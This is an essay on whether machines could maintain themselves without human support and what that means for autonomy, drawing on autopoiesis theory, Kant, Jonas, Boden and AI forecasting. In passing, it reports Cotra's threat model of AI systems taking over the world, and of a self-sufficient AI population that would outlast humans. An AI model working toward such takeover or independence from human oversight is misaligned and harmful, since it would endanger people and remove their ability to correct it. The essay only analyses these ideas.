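# Self-Maintenance Without Human Support as a Threshold for Machine Autonomy

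## What it means for a machine to keep itself going

Machines need energy, repair, new parts and an industry that makes those parts, and people supply nearly all of it. Engineers call some robots and computer programs autonomous because they choose their own actions, but these depend on people as much as a lathe or a lift does. Some biologists and philosophers think the engineers have misapplied the word. They argue that a thing that relies on others for its continued existence does not govern itself, however cleverly it behaves, and that a machine is inert once people stop tending it. The argument has roots in the theoretical biology of the 1970s. Philosophers have since applied it to chatbots, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask the related question of when AI systems could carry on with no people left.

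The Roomba, an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sold by the American company iRobot, drives back to its dock to recharge when its battery runs low. The five models that iRobot launched in the United States in July 2026 all come with docks that empty the robot's dust bin, and most can mop floors and clean their own mops, according to *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026). Owners still have to do the rest of the maintenance. In its maintenance chart, *Roomba care procedure frequency*, iRobot asks them to clean the brushes every week, wipe the charging contacts every month, and fit a new filter every two months, new brushes every six to twelve months and a new front wheel every year. The battery should last at least two to three years, according to iRobot's *Battery maintenance tips for Roomba®*, and then someone has to buy and install a replacement.

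The robot does more of some kinds of upkeep than others. It returns to its dock to recharge, but the dock's electricity comes from a grid that people run. The dock now does some of the work of cleaning the robot, which used to fall to the owner. If a motor fails, a person repairs it, and the robot replaces none of its own parts.

The supply of parts is the kind of support furthest removed from the machine and the easiest to overlook. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. It emerged the next month under the ownership of Picea, its main contract manufacturer and lender, which had provided money and operational support in the meantime (iRobot, 2026). The bankruptcy didn't change the Roombas people already owned, but whether the company would keep selling filters and batteries for them depended at least partly on its outcome.

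Another brand's robot vacuums have lost an outside input, their online service. Neato closed in 2023 after promising five years of that service, and its parent company, Vorwerk, kept it running. In October 2025 Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) gave notice that the service would end early because the old system could no longer meet newer security standards and regulations. The robots still clean a house at the press of a button. App control, cleaning schedules and maps no longer work, according to heise's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*, although the machines themselves had not changed.

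A robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its dock is maintaining itself, because its own activity contributes to its continued existence. Self-sufficiency is much more demanding, since the machine must supply all of its own upkeep, indefinitely, without human labour. Which of the two a writer means can matter a good deal. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on software agents built from language models, defines life-like autonomy as acting so as to contribute to one's own continued existence, which the vacuum cleaner arguably does already, in a small way.

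### Behaving, producing oneself, and getting by unaided

Artificial life researchers do not agree on what autonomy is. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed the definitions in use and sorted them into two families. One family, behavioural autonomy, is choosing and controlling one's actions without step-by-step direction from outside. It comes in degrees and does not depend on who built the system or set its purpose. In one early usage they cite, a robot counted as autonomous if it carried its power and computing on board and had no cable.

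A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains the organisation that makes it the system it is. The model is the living cell, which keeps making the molecules and membrane that do the making, a process biologists call self-production, or autopoiesis. Theorists in this tradition have mostly treated constitutive autonomy as all-or-nothing, and they have excluded machines. Froese and colleagues quote the reason given in a founding paper of 1974 by Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, which is that machines' "realization and permanence as unities is not related to their operation". A car is still a car when it is parked, for example, whereas a cell soon stops being a cell if it stops working.

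Self-sufficiency is a further matter again. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, a 2013 essay by researchers in human-machine teamwork, observe that "autonomy" in everyday speech covers both taking care of oneself and being free of outside control, and that a machine with either may lack the other. Their example is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could have done more by themselves than they did, but a mistake would have been so costly that NASA had a large team of engineers manage them closely. (Bradshaw and colleagues use "self-sufficiency" loosely, for being able to cope with a task unaided. Nobody supposes that a rover could make its own wheels.)

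Behavioural autonomy, constitutive autonomy and self-sufficiency can, at least in principle, occur separately. Self-driving cars and the Curiosity rover have behavioural autonomy, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), but they do not build and maintain their own bodies as cells do. An unstaffed complex of mines, power stations and factories that made every part it needed by following a schedule fixed long ago would be self-sufficient but make almost no choices. It is harder to say whether it would also have constitutive autonomy, because no single machine in it would make itself, though the whole complex might. An artificial cell that renewed its own membrane in a dish while technicians supplied the nutrients would have constitutive autonomy without self-sufficiency. Such a cell is still hypothetical, since biologists cannot yet build a fully autonomous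 cell from scratch, as López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time*. But living things are often in that condition, as when a hospital patient who depends on nurses for every meal goes on making blood and skin.

### The argument and the word "inert"

Put in premises, the argument against machine autonomy is short:

1. A thing that cannot keep itself going is not autonomous.
2. Machines cannot keep themselves going without people.
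3. So machines are not autonomous.

The conclusion follows if the terms keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If "autonomous" means behavioural autonomy, premise 1 looks false, because a self-driving car can steer through traffic even if it can't change its own tyres. If it means self-sufficiency, premise 1 is true but trivial, and the conclusion just repeats premise 2. The argument has some force only if "autonomous" means constitutive autonomy. Premise 1 then expresses a substantive theory, that governing oneself begins with making oneself, and anyone who holds it needs to defend it. The conclusion is also narrower than its wording suggests, because it implies nothing about how well machines can plan, choose or act.

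Premise 2 can mean that machines cannot keep themselves going now, or that they never will. The first claim is hard to dispute. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about nearly everything to do with timing, but Lee does not contest Cotra's guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. The second claim, about all future machines, needs a separate argument.

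In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a version of this idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They hold that an agent must at least sustain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, whereas language models depend on human intervention and tools for their existence and maintenance. They conclude that the models are automata, which carry out long sequences of operations unsupervised but are not autonomous. They also object that a model's goals come from outside, through training, and that it mostly reacts to prompts. Even if a language model could repair its own servers, that would remove at most one of their objections.

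The claim that machines are "inert" is ambiguous, because the word can mean at least three things. One is that a machine stops when nobody tends it. This is true of nearly every machine today, although some run far longer than others before they stop.

A machine can also depend on people in the sense that it has no activity of its own, even while it is running. Jaeger (2023) writes in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at ...". On this view, even a program on a computer that never wore out would have no activity of its own, because its goals would still come from whoever wrote and trained it.

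A machine that cannot maintain itself can still affect people. A buried landmine neither maintains itself nor has goals, yet it can kill someone decades after the army that laid it has left. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Showing that machines stop when people leave therefore does not establish that they do nothing of their own before then, and certainly not that they are harmless.

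### How long, and without what

Whether the same robot can keep itself going depends on how long people leave it alone. A charged Roomba can manage an hour. With a working dock it can more or less manage a week, though its brushes get dirty. After two months its filter is due for replacement, and after a few years its battery gives out. Lee similarly contrasts a prototype humanoid robot, which might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, with a human body, which can work for decades given the right inputs.

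Requiring a machine to keep itself going indefinitely makes more sense as a standard for populations than for individuals, since no individual animal, including a human, could meet it. Cotra applies it to populations. Her self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The individual machines in it could be quite flimsy. Lee concedes that if a thousand humanoid bodies were enough to sustain an AI society, it could get by with robots that broke down every week by repairing or replacing them.

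A machine can be autonomous and still need things from its environment, just as people are autonomous though they die within minutes without air. López-Díaz and Gershenson define an autonomous system as one that regenerates the structures that channel its own processes while remaining open to matter from outside. A fair test would therefore cut a machine off from human labour but leave it sunlight, air and ore. It would also cut off mains electricity, since people have to generate it. Even then, the result would hold only in some surroundings. Bradshaw and colleagues note that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation, so an ordinary home thermostat would not work well outdoors in Antarctica.

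### What would make it a threshold

People can set a threshold for any property. For one based on self-maintenance to be worth caring about, it should not be arbitrary, crossing it should make some difference, and there should be a way to tell whether a machine has crossed it.

If iRobot sold a dock with a small arm that changed a robot vacuum's battery, the dock would take over one more job from the owner, as it already has with emptying the bin. It is hard to see why this job in particular should turn an appliance into an autonomous being. Helping to preserve itself is not enough to make something autonomous, either. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, point out that a candle flame recovers from a small puff of air by burning hotter and restoring its upward draught. They say the flame is not autonomous, because it only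 reacts and cannot select what to do.

Two places to draw the line look less arbitrary. One is the point at which a system begins to produce itself. Varela held in 1979 that a system either does so or does not, though Froese and colleagues also cite the philosopher Mark Bickhard, for whom contributing to one's own persistence comes in kinds and degrees. The other is the point at which a machine population no longer needs any people. That threshold is exact, but the approach to it is gradual, and Cotra herself suspects that weaker milestones will be more useful to policymakers. One of her examples is an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled workers who take instructions from the AI through earpieces.

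The consequences of a machine crossing the threshold depend on how the threshold is defined. Jaeger thinks that self-production gives a living thing goals of its own, beginning with the goal of staying alive. Cotra is interested in whether AI systems could survive without us. If they wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too. An artificial bacterium might have goals in Jaeger's sense and threaten nobody, and a self-sufficient AI industry might be extremely dangerous without having any such goals.

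Both thresholds are weakest, at present, on how to tell whether a machine has crossed them. López-Díaz and Gershenson report no consensus on where a goal-directed system becomes an agent, and they describe their proposed measurable signs as provisional. One could test self-sufficiency by taking the people away and watching what happens. This is easy with a vacuum cleaner, and the Neato shutdown did roughly that for a single input, but nobody can do it with the world's chip factories and power stations. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count how many people it still needs. She also expects an ambiguous period in which humans do odd jobs and it is unclear how replaceable they are.

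Responses to the argument fall into roughly four groups. Some people accept it because they take autonomy to be self-production, and Jaeger adds that algorithms will almost certainly never achieve it. Others keep that standard but think machines could meet it; Varela himself wrote in 1979 that self-producing systems could, in principle, be made. A third group rejects premise 1. Bächle does so in effect in *The age of machine autonomy?*, arguing that no human or machine is fully self-sufficient and that autonomy exists only within relations of dependence. A fourth group, including Cotra, sets aside what machines are and treats self-sufficiency as a matter of power, because people could no longer count on self-sufficient AI systems needing them.

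## The case that only self-producing systems are autonomous

### The watch and the tree

The view that a thing must make itself before it can govern itself is much older than the word "autopoiesis". In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a living thing. One wheel in a watch moves another but does not make it, and a watch does not make other watches. Nor does it replace lost parts, make up for faults in its manufacture, or repair itself. Organisms do all of these things. Kant concluded that a machine has only moving power, while an organism also has "formative power", which it passes on to materials that lack it.

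Self-repair is the item on Kant's list that engineers are most likely to achieve in a machine. The distinction behind the list is harder to overcome because it concerns where parts come from. In anything made for a purpose, including a watch, each part has its shape and place because of the whole. In an organism, Kant also requires the parts to produce one another. A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping it repeatedly will kill it. A tree also grows by turning outside matter into its own material. A watch fitted with a device that repaired its wheels would overcome Kant's objection about self-repair, but it would not meet his condition for an organism unless it also made the device.

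Kant thought people cannot help judging organisms as if they had purposes, and that doing so is a good guide to research, but he denied that it amounts to knowledge of how nature works. This was partly because he took causation to run only from cause to effect, which left no room for parts that cause each other. Wandschneider (2025) argues in *Life as Self-Maintenance* that this is no longer a difficulty, because feedback loops, in which the outcome of a process becomes its input, are ordinary causal systems. Kant's successors in theoretical biology mostly agree, and want to say that the parts of an organism do in fact exist by means of one another.

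The philosopher Hans Jonas added the idea of need. A living thing constantly exchanges its matter for new matter. *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas* (Marcos, 2023) explains that Jonas saw a kind of freedom in this, because the organism stays the same individual without depending on any particular atoms. But it dies if the exchange stops, so Jonas called its freedom "needful". He had the main idea early, since one of the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* describes life as an organising form "which has itself for a goal".

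Jonas argues that freedom grows from plants to people, though every organism still depends on what it takes in. A plant's roots and leaves touch what they absorb. An animal has to sense its food at a distance, want it and move to get it, so it can choose between sources but can also go hungry.

An organism differs from an old car whose parts have nearly all been replaced, because a mechanic replaces the car's parts, and the car can spend a winter in a garage with no exchange at all. Marcos criticises Jonas for applying the word "freedom" to every organism and for saying nothing about reproduction. "Freedom" does seem a strong word for what a microbe has. Later writers mainly took from Jonas the link between metabolism and self-concern. Hverven (2021) describes this link as a central inspiration for enactivism, a school of thought that tries to explain the directedness and meaning of mental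 life by starting from biological autonomy.

### Autopoiesis in a cell

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) wanted to define life without mentioning purposes or vital forces. They accepted that organisms are machines and asked what kind. They answered that an organism is an autopoietic machine, meaning a network of processes that produces components. Through their interactions, these components must keep regenerating the network that produced them. They must also make the network a distinct unit in space by fixing its boundary.

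In a bacterium, for example, enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) turn nutrients into fatty molecules called lipids, among other things. The lipids form a thin membrane around the cell. This membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react, while proteins set into it let nutrients in and waste out. If the membrane burst, the contents would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The membrane also depends on these reactions to renew it and would eventually fall apart without them. The cell's products therefore keep production going and form the boundary between the cell and its surroundings.

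Moreno and colleagues point out that a cell has to pump ions across its membrane against the direction they would naturally flow, because otherwise water would enter and burst it. Reactions inside the cell supply the energy for this pumping, and they continue only because the pumping has kept the cell whole. Moreno and colleagues use the example to correct the original theory, which treated an organism's effects on its surroundings as a by-product of producing itself. On their account, producing itself partly consists of acting on its surroundings.

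A moving car is also a chain of processes, but none of them makes its pistons or tyres, which come from factories. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, because their operation produces something other than themselves. They define an autonomous machine as one that subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organisation. An allopoietic machine can change only in ways that continue to serve some other product, so by this definition no allopoietic machine is autonomous, including a self-driving car.

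Under this definition, an organism can be autonomous and still be useful to others. Yeast in a brewery makes alcohol for the brewer while also making more yeast. Maturana and Varela allow that an autopoietic system can serve as a component in somebody else's process without any change in its own organisation.

They also conclude that an observer has to decide where an allopoietic machine ends. For example, a person pricing a replacement robot vacuum and a person studying how it navigates may disagree about whether its dock is part of the robot. A cell doesn't need an observer to decide this because it produces its own boundary.

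In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) trace the distinction between behavioural and constitutive autonomy to the embryologist Paul Weiss, who separated a system's operation from its maintenance. Behavioural autonomy concerns operation, and constitutive autonomy concerns maintenance in the strong sense that the system produces itself. Bich and Arnellos also argue that self-production makes a system unstable, because its components are always being transformed, and that it can occur only where components transform one another as molecules do. If they are right, a machine assembled from durable parts is a poor candidate for constitutive autonomy even if it can replace those parts, since they would not transform one another between replacements.

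### What a flame lacks

A candle flame also keeps itself going, by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen, but Moreno and colleagues do not count it as autonomous. The philosopher Mark Bickhard drew the line in a similar place, with a more precise test. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) summarises his distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. The flame has the simple kind, because it cannot switch to doing anything else if conditions get worse. A bacterium has the recursive kind, because it switches between two ways of moving as conditions change, which tends to keep it alive. It swims straight on while the sugar around it is increasing, and otherwise tumbles until it finds a better direction.

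A Roomba does fairly well on that test, though, because it stops cleaning to recharge. Bickhard's step from flame to bacterium separates organisms from fires, but it doesn't obviously separate them from household appliances. To draw that second distinction, a defender of the view has to ask where the machinery for switching comes from. The bacterium built its own sensors and motor, whereas iRobot built the Roomba's.

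The biologist Stuart Kauffman requires an autonomous system to use its work to build the constraints that make its work possible. He uses "work" in the physicist's sense of a channelled release of energy. Petrol burning in an open dish only warms the air, but in an engine's cylinder it pushes a piston. The cylinder is a constraint, and making it took work that the engine did not do. Moreno and colleagues quote Kauffman's summary of the cycle, "work begets constraints begets work", and see in it a natural basis for talk of function. A part of such a system has a function when it contributes to keeping the system going, whether or not a designer intended that.

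Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio generalized the cycle into an account called the closure of constraints. A structure is a constraint on a process over a given period if it affects the process and remains unchanged throughout that period. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction would hardly occur without it and the enzyme emerges intact. Over a longer period, the enzyme degrades and the cell has to make another. On this scale the enzyme is itself a product, and making it depends on other constraints, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. A set of constraints is closed if every member depends on at least one other member for its production or repair, and at least one other member depends on it in the same way.

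The second half of that condition would exclude a hair if nothing in the body depended on it, even though the hair depends on the rest of the body. The first half excludes the engine's cylinder because no other part of the engine replaces it, even though a good deal depends on it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson make time scales central. Constraints act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds, so an observer cannot detect closure from a single moment or a short period. Someone who watched a highly automated factory for a week might well conclude that it ran itself. Over ten years its bearings, belts and controllers would wear out, and the observer would see whether the factory's own processes produced the replacements or outside suppliers delivered them.

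Closure is compatible with eating and breathing because only the set of constraints has to be closed, and these constraints channel the matter and energy that flow through the system. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, note that the original theory treats living things as essentially open to matter and energy, taking in nutrients and getting rid of waste. Bich and Arnellos mention the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's version, in which an organism is closed to efficient causes (the things that do the making) and open to material causes (the materials they use).

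The same distinction affects which kinds of upkeep should count against a machine. Running on mains electricity shows that a machine is not self-sufficient, but on this account it counts against the machine no more than feeding on a host counts against a tapeworm. Today's machines fall short because other things make their constraints, namely their motors, chips and casings. A robot with its own solar panel would do no better if it still needed a factory to replace the panel.

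### From precariousness to norms

The account so far describes a kind of organisation but does not explain why that organisation should be called "autonomy", which means giving oneself the law. Its defenders start their explanation from precariousness.

A bacterium exists only as long as its own processes keep rebuilding it. Some of what it does helps keep it in existence, and some of what it does or undergoes tends to destroy it. This difference does not depend on what anyone observes or wants, so it provides a standard by which things can go well or badly for the bacterium. The standard belongs to the bacterium because it exists only through the bacterium's own activity. Such a standard gives a system a law of its own, and without one a system can only meet or fail standards that somebody else has set.

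The standard example is sucrose, which has the same structure everywhere but is food only in relation to an organism, such as a bacterium, whose metabolism can use it. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) add an old observation by the anatomist Xavier Bichat that rocks and planets do not fall ill. The distinction between healthy and diseased is essential to medicine but has no role in physics.

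A robot vacuum that misses a corner has failed by its owner's standard, but the robot will be in the same state tomorrow whether the floor is clean or dirty. Letting the battery run flat looks more like a failure by the robot's own standard. Yet the robot stays in one piece and will work again when somebody carries it to the dock, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down.

Hinrichs and colleagues extend the contrast to software, arguing that a simulation can be suspended indefinitely and resumed without loss, while a physical system that depends on a constant flow of energy disintegrates once the flow stops. They call this difference philosophically decisive, which seems too strong because some living things can also be paused. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years. One could reply that a frozen embryo is inactive and so not autonomous until it thaws, but a defender of software autonomy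 could say the same of a paused program. A difference does remain, because a running program normally does nothing to keep its computer intact, and the hardware would last about as long running a different program.

The argument conflicts with the theory it grew out of. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela hold that purposes and functions belong to an observer's description of a machine, including a living one, and not to its organisation. A person can therefore accept the definition of autopoiesis and still deny that anything is good or bad for a bacterium. Maturana kept this view, but Varela, according to Moreno and colleagues, moved closer to Kant at the end of his life.

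Villalobos and Ward think Maturana drew the right lesson. Enactivists say that an organism is directed at its surroundings because its sensing and moving depend on each other and so form a closed loop. Villalobos and Ward object that a closed loop, like a circle, doesn't point at anything, because no part of it is the target of the rest. A bacterium's selective response to sugar doesn't show that it is directed at sugar either, since a flame burns in oxygen but not in nitrogen, and nobody says that the flame seeks or values oxygen.

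This is a good objection to deriving norms from circularity. It is less clearly an objection to deriving them from precariousness, because continuing and ceasing to exist are not symmetrical in the way that two halves of a loop are. But if being at risk of ending were enough to give a system a standard of its own, a flame would have one because it can go out, and almost everyone in this debate agrees that it doesn't. Defenders therefore have to combine precariousness with Bickhard's switching and with closure, so that the system at risk also makes the equipment it uses to deal with the risk.

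Even the combination may be less rare than they would like. Hinrichs and colleagues examine dusty plasmas, which are clouds of fine dust in electrically charged gas. Under some conditions the grains form helical strings. The grains carry like charges, which should push them apart, but the flow of gas around them creates attractions that hold them together, and the strings in turn channel the flow. Without the flow the strings dissolve at once. According to Hinrichs and colleagues, this is closure of constraints in inorganic matter, and it gives the plasma the sort of stake in continuing that Bickhard had in mind. They do not say that plasmas are alive, and they admit that laboratory plasmas rely on a voltage and a gas supply imposed from outside, so the closure is incomplete by Rosen's strict standard. Readers who find it absurd that things could go badly for a cloud of dust have some reason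 to doubt the argument, but accepting that possibility means giving up the idea that only biological material can have norms.

Showing that something would end a system is also not enough to show that it would be bad for the system. Closure does seem to support a modest standard, by which a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned. It is much less obvious that a bacterium minds what happens to it, and whether any of this bears on consciousness is a separate question. The argument may need only the modest standard, since it concludes only that organisms have norms that do not come from a user.

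It is harder to show that only precariousness could supply such norms. We can imagine a person who needs no food and cannot be harmed, but who makes promises, pursues projects and regrets mistakes. This person seems to have standards and to live by them, although no failure could threaten their existence. A follower of Jonas might reply that we can imagine such a person only by drawing on the lives of creatures who can die. That may be how we come by the idea, but it does not show that the idea is incoherent. If the idea is coherent, precariousness is one source of norms among others.

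### The argument applied to AI

Soto and Sonnenschein, biologists at Tufts University, apply this view to AI. They define an autonomous agent as one that maintains its own identity and acts on its surroundings for its own benefit, according to its own norms. Cells meet this definition, but viruses do not, because they cannot do anything without a host cell. Ecosystems do not meet it either, because they contain agents but are not agents themselves. Soto and Sonnenschein think that when a machine appears to act for itself, the agency belongs to the people who made it. They conclude that AI is unlikely to ever have its own agency, and that the pressing danger is harm for which its human designers and users are responsible.

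Soto and Sonnenschein give several reasons, some better than others. One is that an AI system could not maintain or reproduce itself or generate its own hardware, which people design. This is true of present systems, but they apply it to any purported AI agent without arguing that the situation could never change.

Another reason for pessimism is that it is unclear who would judge whether an AI system's actions had succeeded, the system or its creator. For a chatbot, the judge is plainly the creator, or perhaps the customer. But this repeats the argument from norms, so it gives no independent ground for pessimism. If a machine did produce and maintain itself, then under the theory the machine would be the judge, which supplies the answer that Soto and Sonnenschein say is missing.

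They emphasise material most. A hammer can be made of steel or brass, and a program can run on many computers, but they hold that an organism's functions are inseparable from the proteins, membranes and DNA that carry them out. They infer that agency is also inseparable from its natural material. But although every agent biologists have studied is made of cells, it does not follow that every possible agent must be. Maturana and Varela took the opposite position, that an organisation can be realised in many kinds of components as long as the components are related in the right way. Bich and Arnellos take a middle position, requiring components that transform one another as molecules do, but not the specific molecules found in living things.

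A narrower version of the point about material is more persuasive. Self-production is a physical process, and a program considered apart from any computer does not wear out and has nothing to rebuild. An autonomous machine in this sense would have to be a body or a population of bodies, perhaps including the computers, and the program would be one constraint within it.

### Whether origins matter

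Soto and Sonnenschein call their remaining reason historicity. Every organism comes from an earlier organism and carries the results of a long and accidental evolutionary history. An AI system has no such ancestry, and neither does a flame, which can start wherever there is fuel and heat.

As a strict requirement, this would exclude the first living cells, which had no living parents, and a bacterium that chemists had assembled atom by atom to match a natural one. Such a bacterium would feed, swim towards sugar and fall apart if it stopped working, just as the natural one would. Its lack of living ancestors seems to be the only difference.

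Moreno and colleagues also want the theory to include history, but for a different reason. They object that autopoiesis is ahistorical and cannot explain how some organisms come to be more autonomous than others. They think the layered control in animals, where a nervous system regulates the metabolism that sustains it, could only have built up over many rounds of evolution. This is a claim about how systems become highly autonomous, and it does not make ancestry part of what autonomy is. It does give engineers a reason to expect slow progress, and perhaps to let artificial systems evolve or develop instead of planning them completely.

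Their argument about design comes closer to a real obstacle. A system made by strict design can hardly be autonomous, they say. Either its actions leave its identity as the designer fixed it, or they change its identity, and then the system is no longer the direct result of the design. The second possibility means that a system can start as a designer's product and later stop being one. Suppose engineers built a machine that, over the years, replaced all its parts with parts it had made and also changed its own design. The engineers would have started the machine but made none of its current parts, and it would be odd to keep crediting them with its organisation.

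### Ruled out for now

It is unclear whether the argument rules out autonomous machines altogether or only shows that the ones we have are not autonomous. Kant wrote that artificial instruments can never have parts that produce one another. But he was thinking of the instruments craftsmen made, in which an outside maker shapes every part, and he offered no separate proof that nobody could start a process in which the parts produce one another.

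Maturana and Varela, who did most to define self-production, see no good reason to deny that humans could manufacture a living system. They say that people who resist the idea must assume either that life is too complicated for us or that its principles are unknowable, and that neither assumption has been proven. They also predict that such people will keep adding requirements whenever an artificial system meets the old ones. The demand for an evolutionary history looks a little like an example of this.

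Moreno and colleagues accept that if people produced an artificial autonomous system, we might call it alive. Its being alive would then matter more to us than its being artificial. In Maturana and Varela's theory, such a system would be alive almost by definition, since any autopoietic physical system counts as living. If only living things are autonomous, then an autonomous artefact would be alive, but it doesn't follow that no artefact is autonomous. Anyone who insists that a living artefact would no longer be a machine makes the conclusion true by changing what "machine" means.

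López-Díaz and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 work on agency. They reject the assumption that agency comes automatically with life, and they think Maturana and Varela and some of Moreno's own work risk making it. They consider having one's own purposes one sign among several, which cannot by itself distinguish every organism from every possible machine. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which Soto and Sonnenschein conflate. They define an agent as an autonomous system that also adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A machine could therefore conceivably become autonomous in the constitutive sense without being an agent. A diagram with a loop in it would not establish either autonomy or agency, so López-Díaz and Gershenson ask for evidence from the actual materials, including how they change over time and respond to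 experimental interference.

The theory excludes nearly every machine that people now call autonomous, and better software would not change that. Even a car that drove perfectly would contribute nothing to making its own parts. A transport regulator who only wants to know whether the car can be left to drive alone need not worry about this, but someone who wants to know whether the car has any goals that are not ours has more reason to take the theory seriously.

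How demanding the standard is also depends on how literally one takes the comparison with metabolism, a word for which the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished weaker and stronger senses. On a strict reading, a machine qualifies only if its parts are always breaking down and being remade by the others, and no present robot even approximates this. On a looser reading, the machine would only have to replace its constraints through its own activity before they fail, however long they last.

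## The case that a machine could meet that standard

Someone can agree that autonomy requires self-maintenance and still deny that this rules out machines. That position is easier to defend the less a machine would have to maintain. "Metabolism" can mean at least three things, and some machines already have one in the weaker senses, although people often say that only organisms do.

### Three senses of metabolism

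In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), Margaret Boden asks whether creatures that exist only inside a computer could be alive. In the weakest sense she distinguishes, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist and to persist as a single material thing. Simulated creatures meet this test. For example, the self-copying strings of code that compete for memory in Tom Ray's virtual world, Tierra, would vanish if the computer were unplugged. A bacterium also passes, as does a self-charging robot, provided we mean the working robot rather than its casing, which would survive a flat battery. An active volcano would seem to pass too, which suggests that dependence on energy alone is too weak a test.

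A stronger sense adds an energy budget. The creature has its own finite supply of energy, uses it for its activities, and stops when it can get no more. Bacteria have such a budget, and so do self-charging robots. Boden's example is a pair of mechanical "tortoises" from around 1950 that broke off whatever they were doing to recharge, and a Roomba does much the same. Even elaborate simulated creatures lack such a budget. The computer game *Creatures* gave its creatures, called norns, a virtual body chemistry with 255 substances, including a model of how glucose is used up. But there was no actual glucose, and the only real energy was the electricity that ran the computer.

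Neither of these senses covers how the creature's body is built and maintained, which is one of the main things biologists want to explain. In the biologist's sense, a metabolism uses and budgets energy to build and maintain the body as well as to power behaviour, as a bacterium's does. A norn has no body to maintain, and a self-charging robot uses its energy to move a body that a factory built. Boden says that such robots do not have bodies, because she reserves the word for something that a metabolism has made.

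In 1998 Boden applied this verdict to robots "as currently envisaged". The abstract of the published version, *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), goes further and rules out any non-biochemical living robot. To get from the first claim to the second, she needs to show that only biochemistry can build and maintain a body.

### Whether a body needs biochemistry

Boden starts from the fact that an organism cannot create matter. To grow or repair itself, it has to synthesise new molecules that become part of it. Like every physical thing, it also tends towards disorder, so it must keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. An organism that could use energy only as it collected it would be at risk whenever the supply failed, so storing even a little would be a great advantage. To do that, it has to convert energy into some substance, break that substance down later, and deal with the waste. Boden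 concludes that a metabolism must continually balance building up and breaking down, and that this requires a complex biochemistry.

Nearly every step before the conclusion also applies to robots. A robot wears out, needs energy to repair itself, and does better with a battery than without one. Electricity can power many different jobs, much as the molecule ATP does in a cell. The step about storage concerns what evolution would favour, so it makes storage likely but not necessary. The argument does show that any body that builds itself needs many linked processes to turn raw matter into parts, power the work and get rid of waste. Some of these processes would have to be chemical, since making copper wire from ore requires chemistry, but smelting copper isn't biochemistry.

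Boden allows that a future robot might live on some exotic biochemistry, which in principle need not be based on carbon, although carbon may be the only element that forms enough stable and complex molecules. She also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued that even an alien biochemistry would have to rely on molecules that drift about and recognise each other by shape, not on assembly by precise positioning. Factory robots assemble things by precise positioning, which is a good reason not to call what they do biochemistry, but it doesn't settle whether such robots could maintain themselves.

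Bergareche and Ruiz-Mirazo (1999), in *Metabolism and the problem of its universalization*, offer Boden better support. They defend the hypothesis that producing components and managing energy are deeply intertwined in a basic living system. If so, engineers could not copy a cell's organisation by giving a robot a battery and a separate workshop, because separating the two processes would change the organisation. This would still restrict how the processes fit together more than which substances carry them out.

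In a later article, *Alien life* (2003), Boden glosses metabolism as "biochemical fine-tuning". A robot made of metal and silicon then lacks metabolism by definition, which shows little about what it can do. That may not matter for Boden's purpose, since she was asking what counts as alive. The question for autonomy is whether the robot could produce and maintain its own body, and her argument shows only that this would be complicated.

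### A robot that orders its own spare parts

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who cites metabolism against computer consciousness has to show both that metabolism is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. A similar burden of proof falls on people who think that machines could not maintain themselves without human support.

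In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), Schwitzgebel challenges the second claim by describing an imaginary robot. He is responding to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI could be conscious, partly because it is not autopoietic (*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, 2025). The robot runs on solar power and walks towards light when its charge is low. Unlike a Roomba, it falls apart if the power fails, because electromagnets hold its modules together.

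If electromagnets hold a robot's modules together, the robot falls apart when its battery goes flat. This answers the objection that a robot without power stays in one piece. The answer is fairly weak, because the modules would be undamaged and anyone could put them back together, whereas a starved bacterium's molecules break down. Still, it shows that engineers could build some precariousness into a machine.

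The robot also checks itself for faults. If the upper part of its left leg breaks, it orders a new one, scans the delivery to check that it is compatible, detaches the damaged part and installs the replacement. It can also replace its own processors. It has three, and if one malfunctions, the other two eject it and keep the robot running until a new one arrives.

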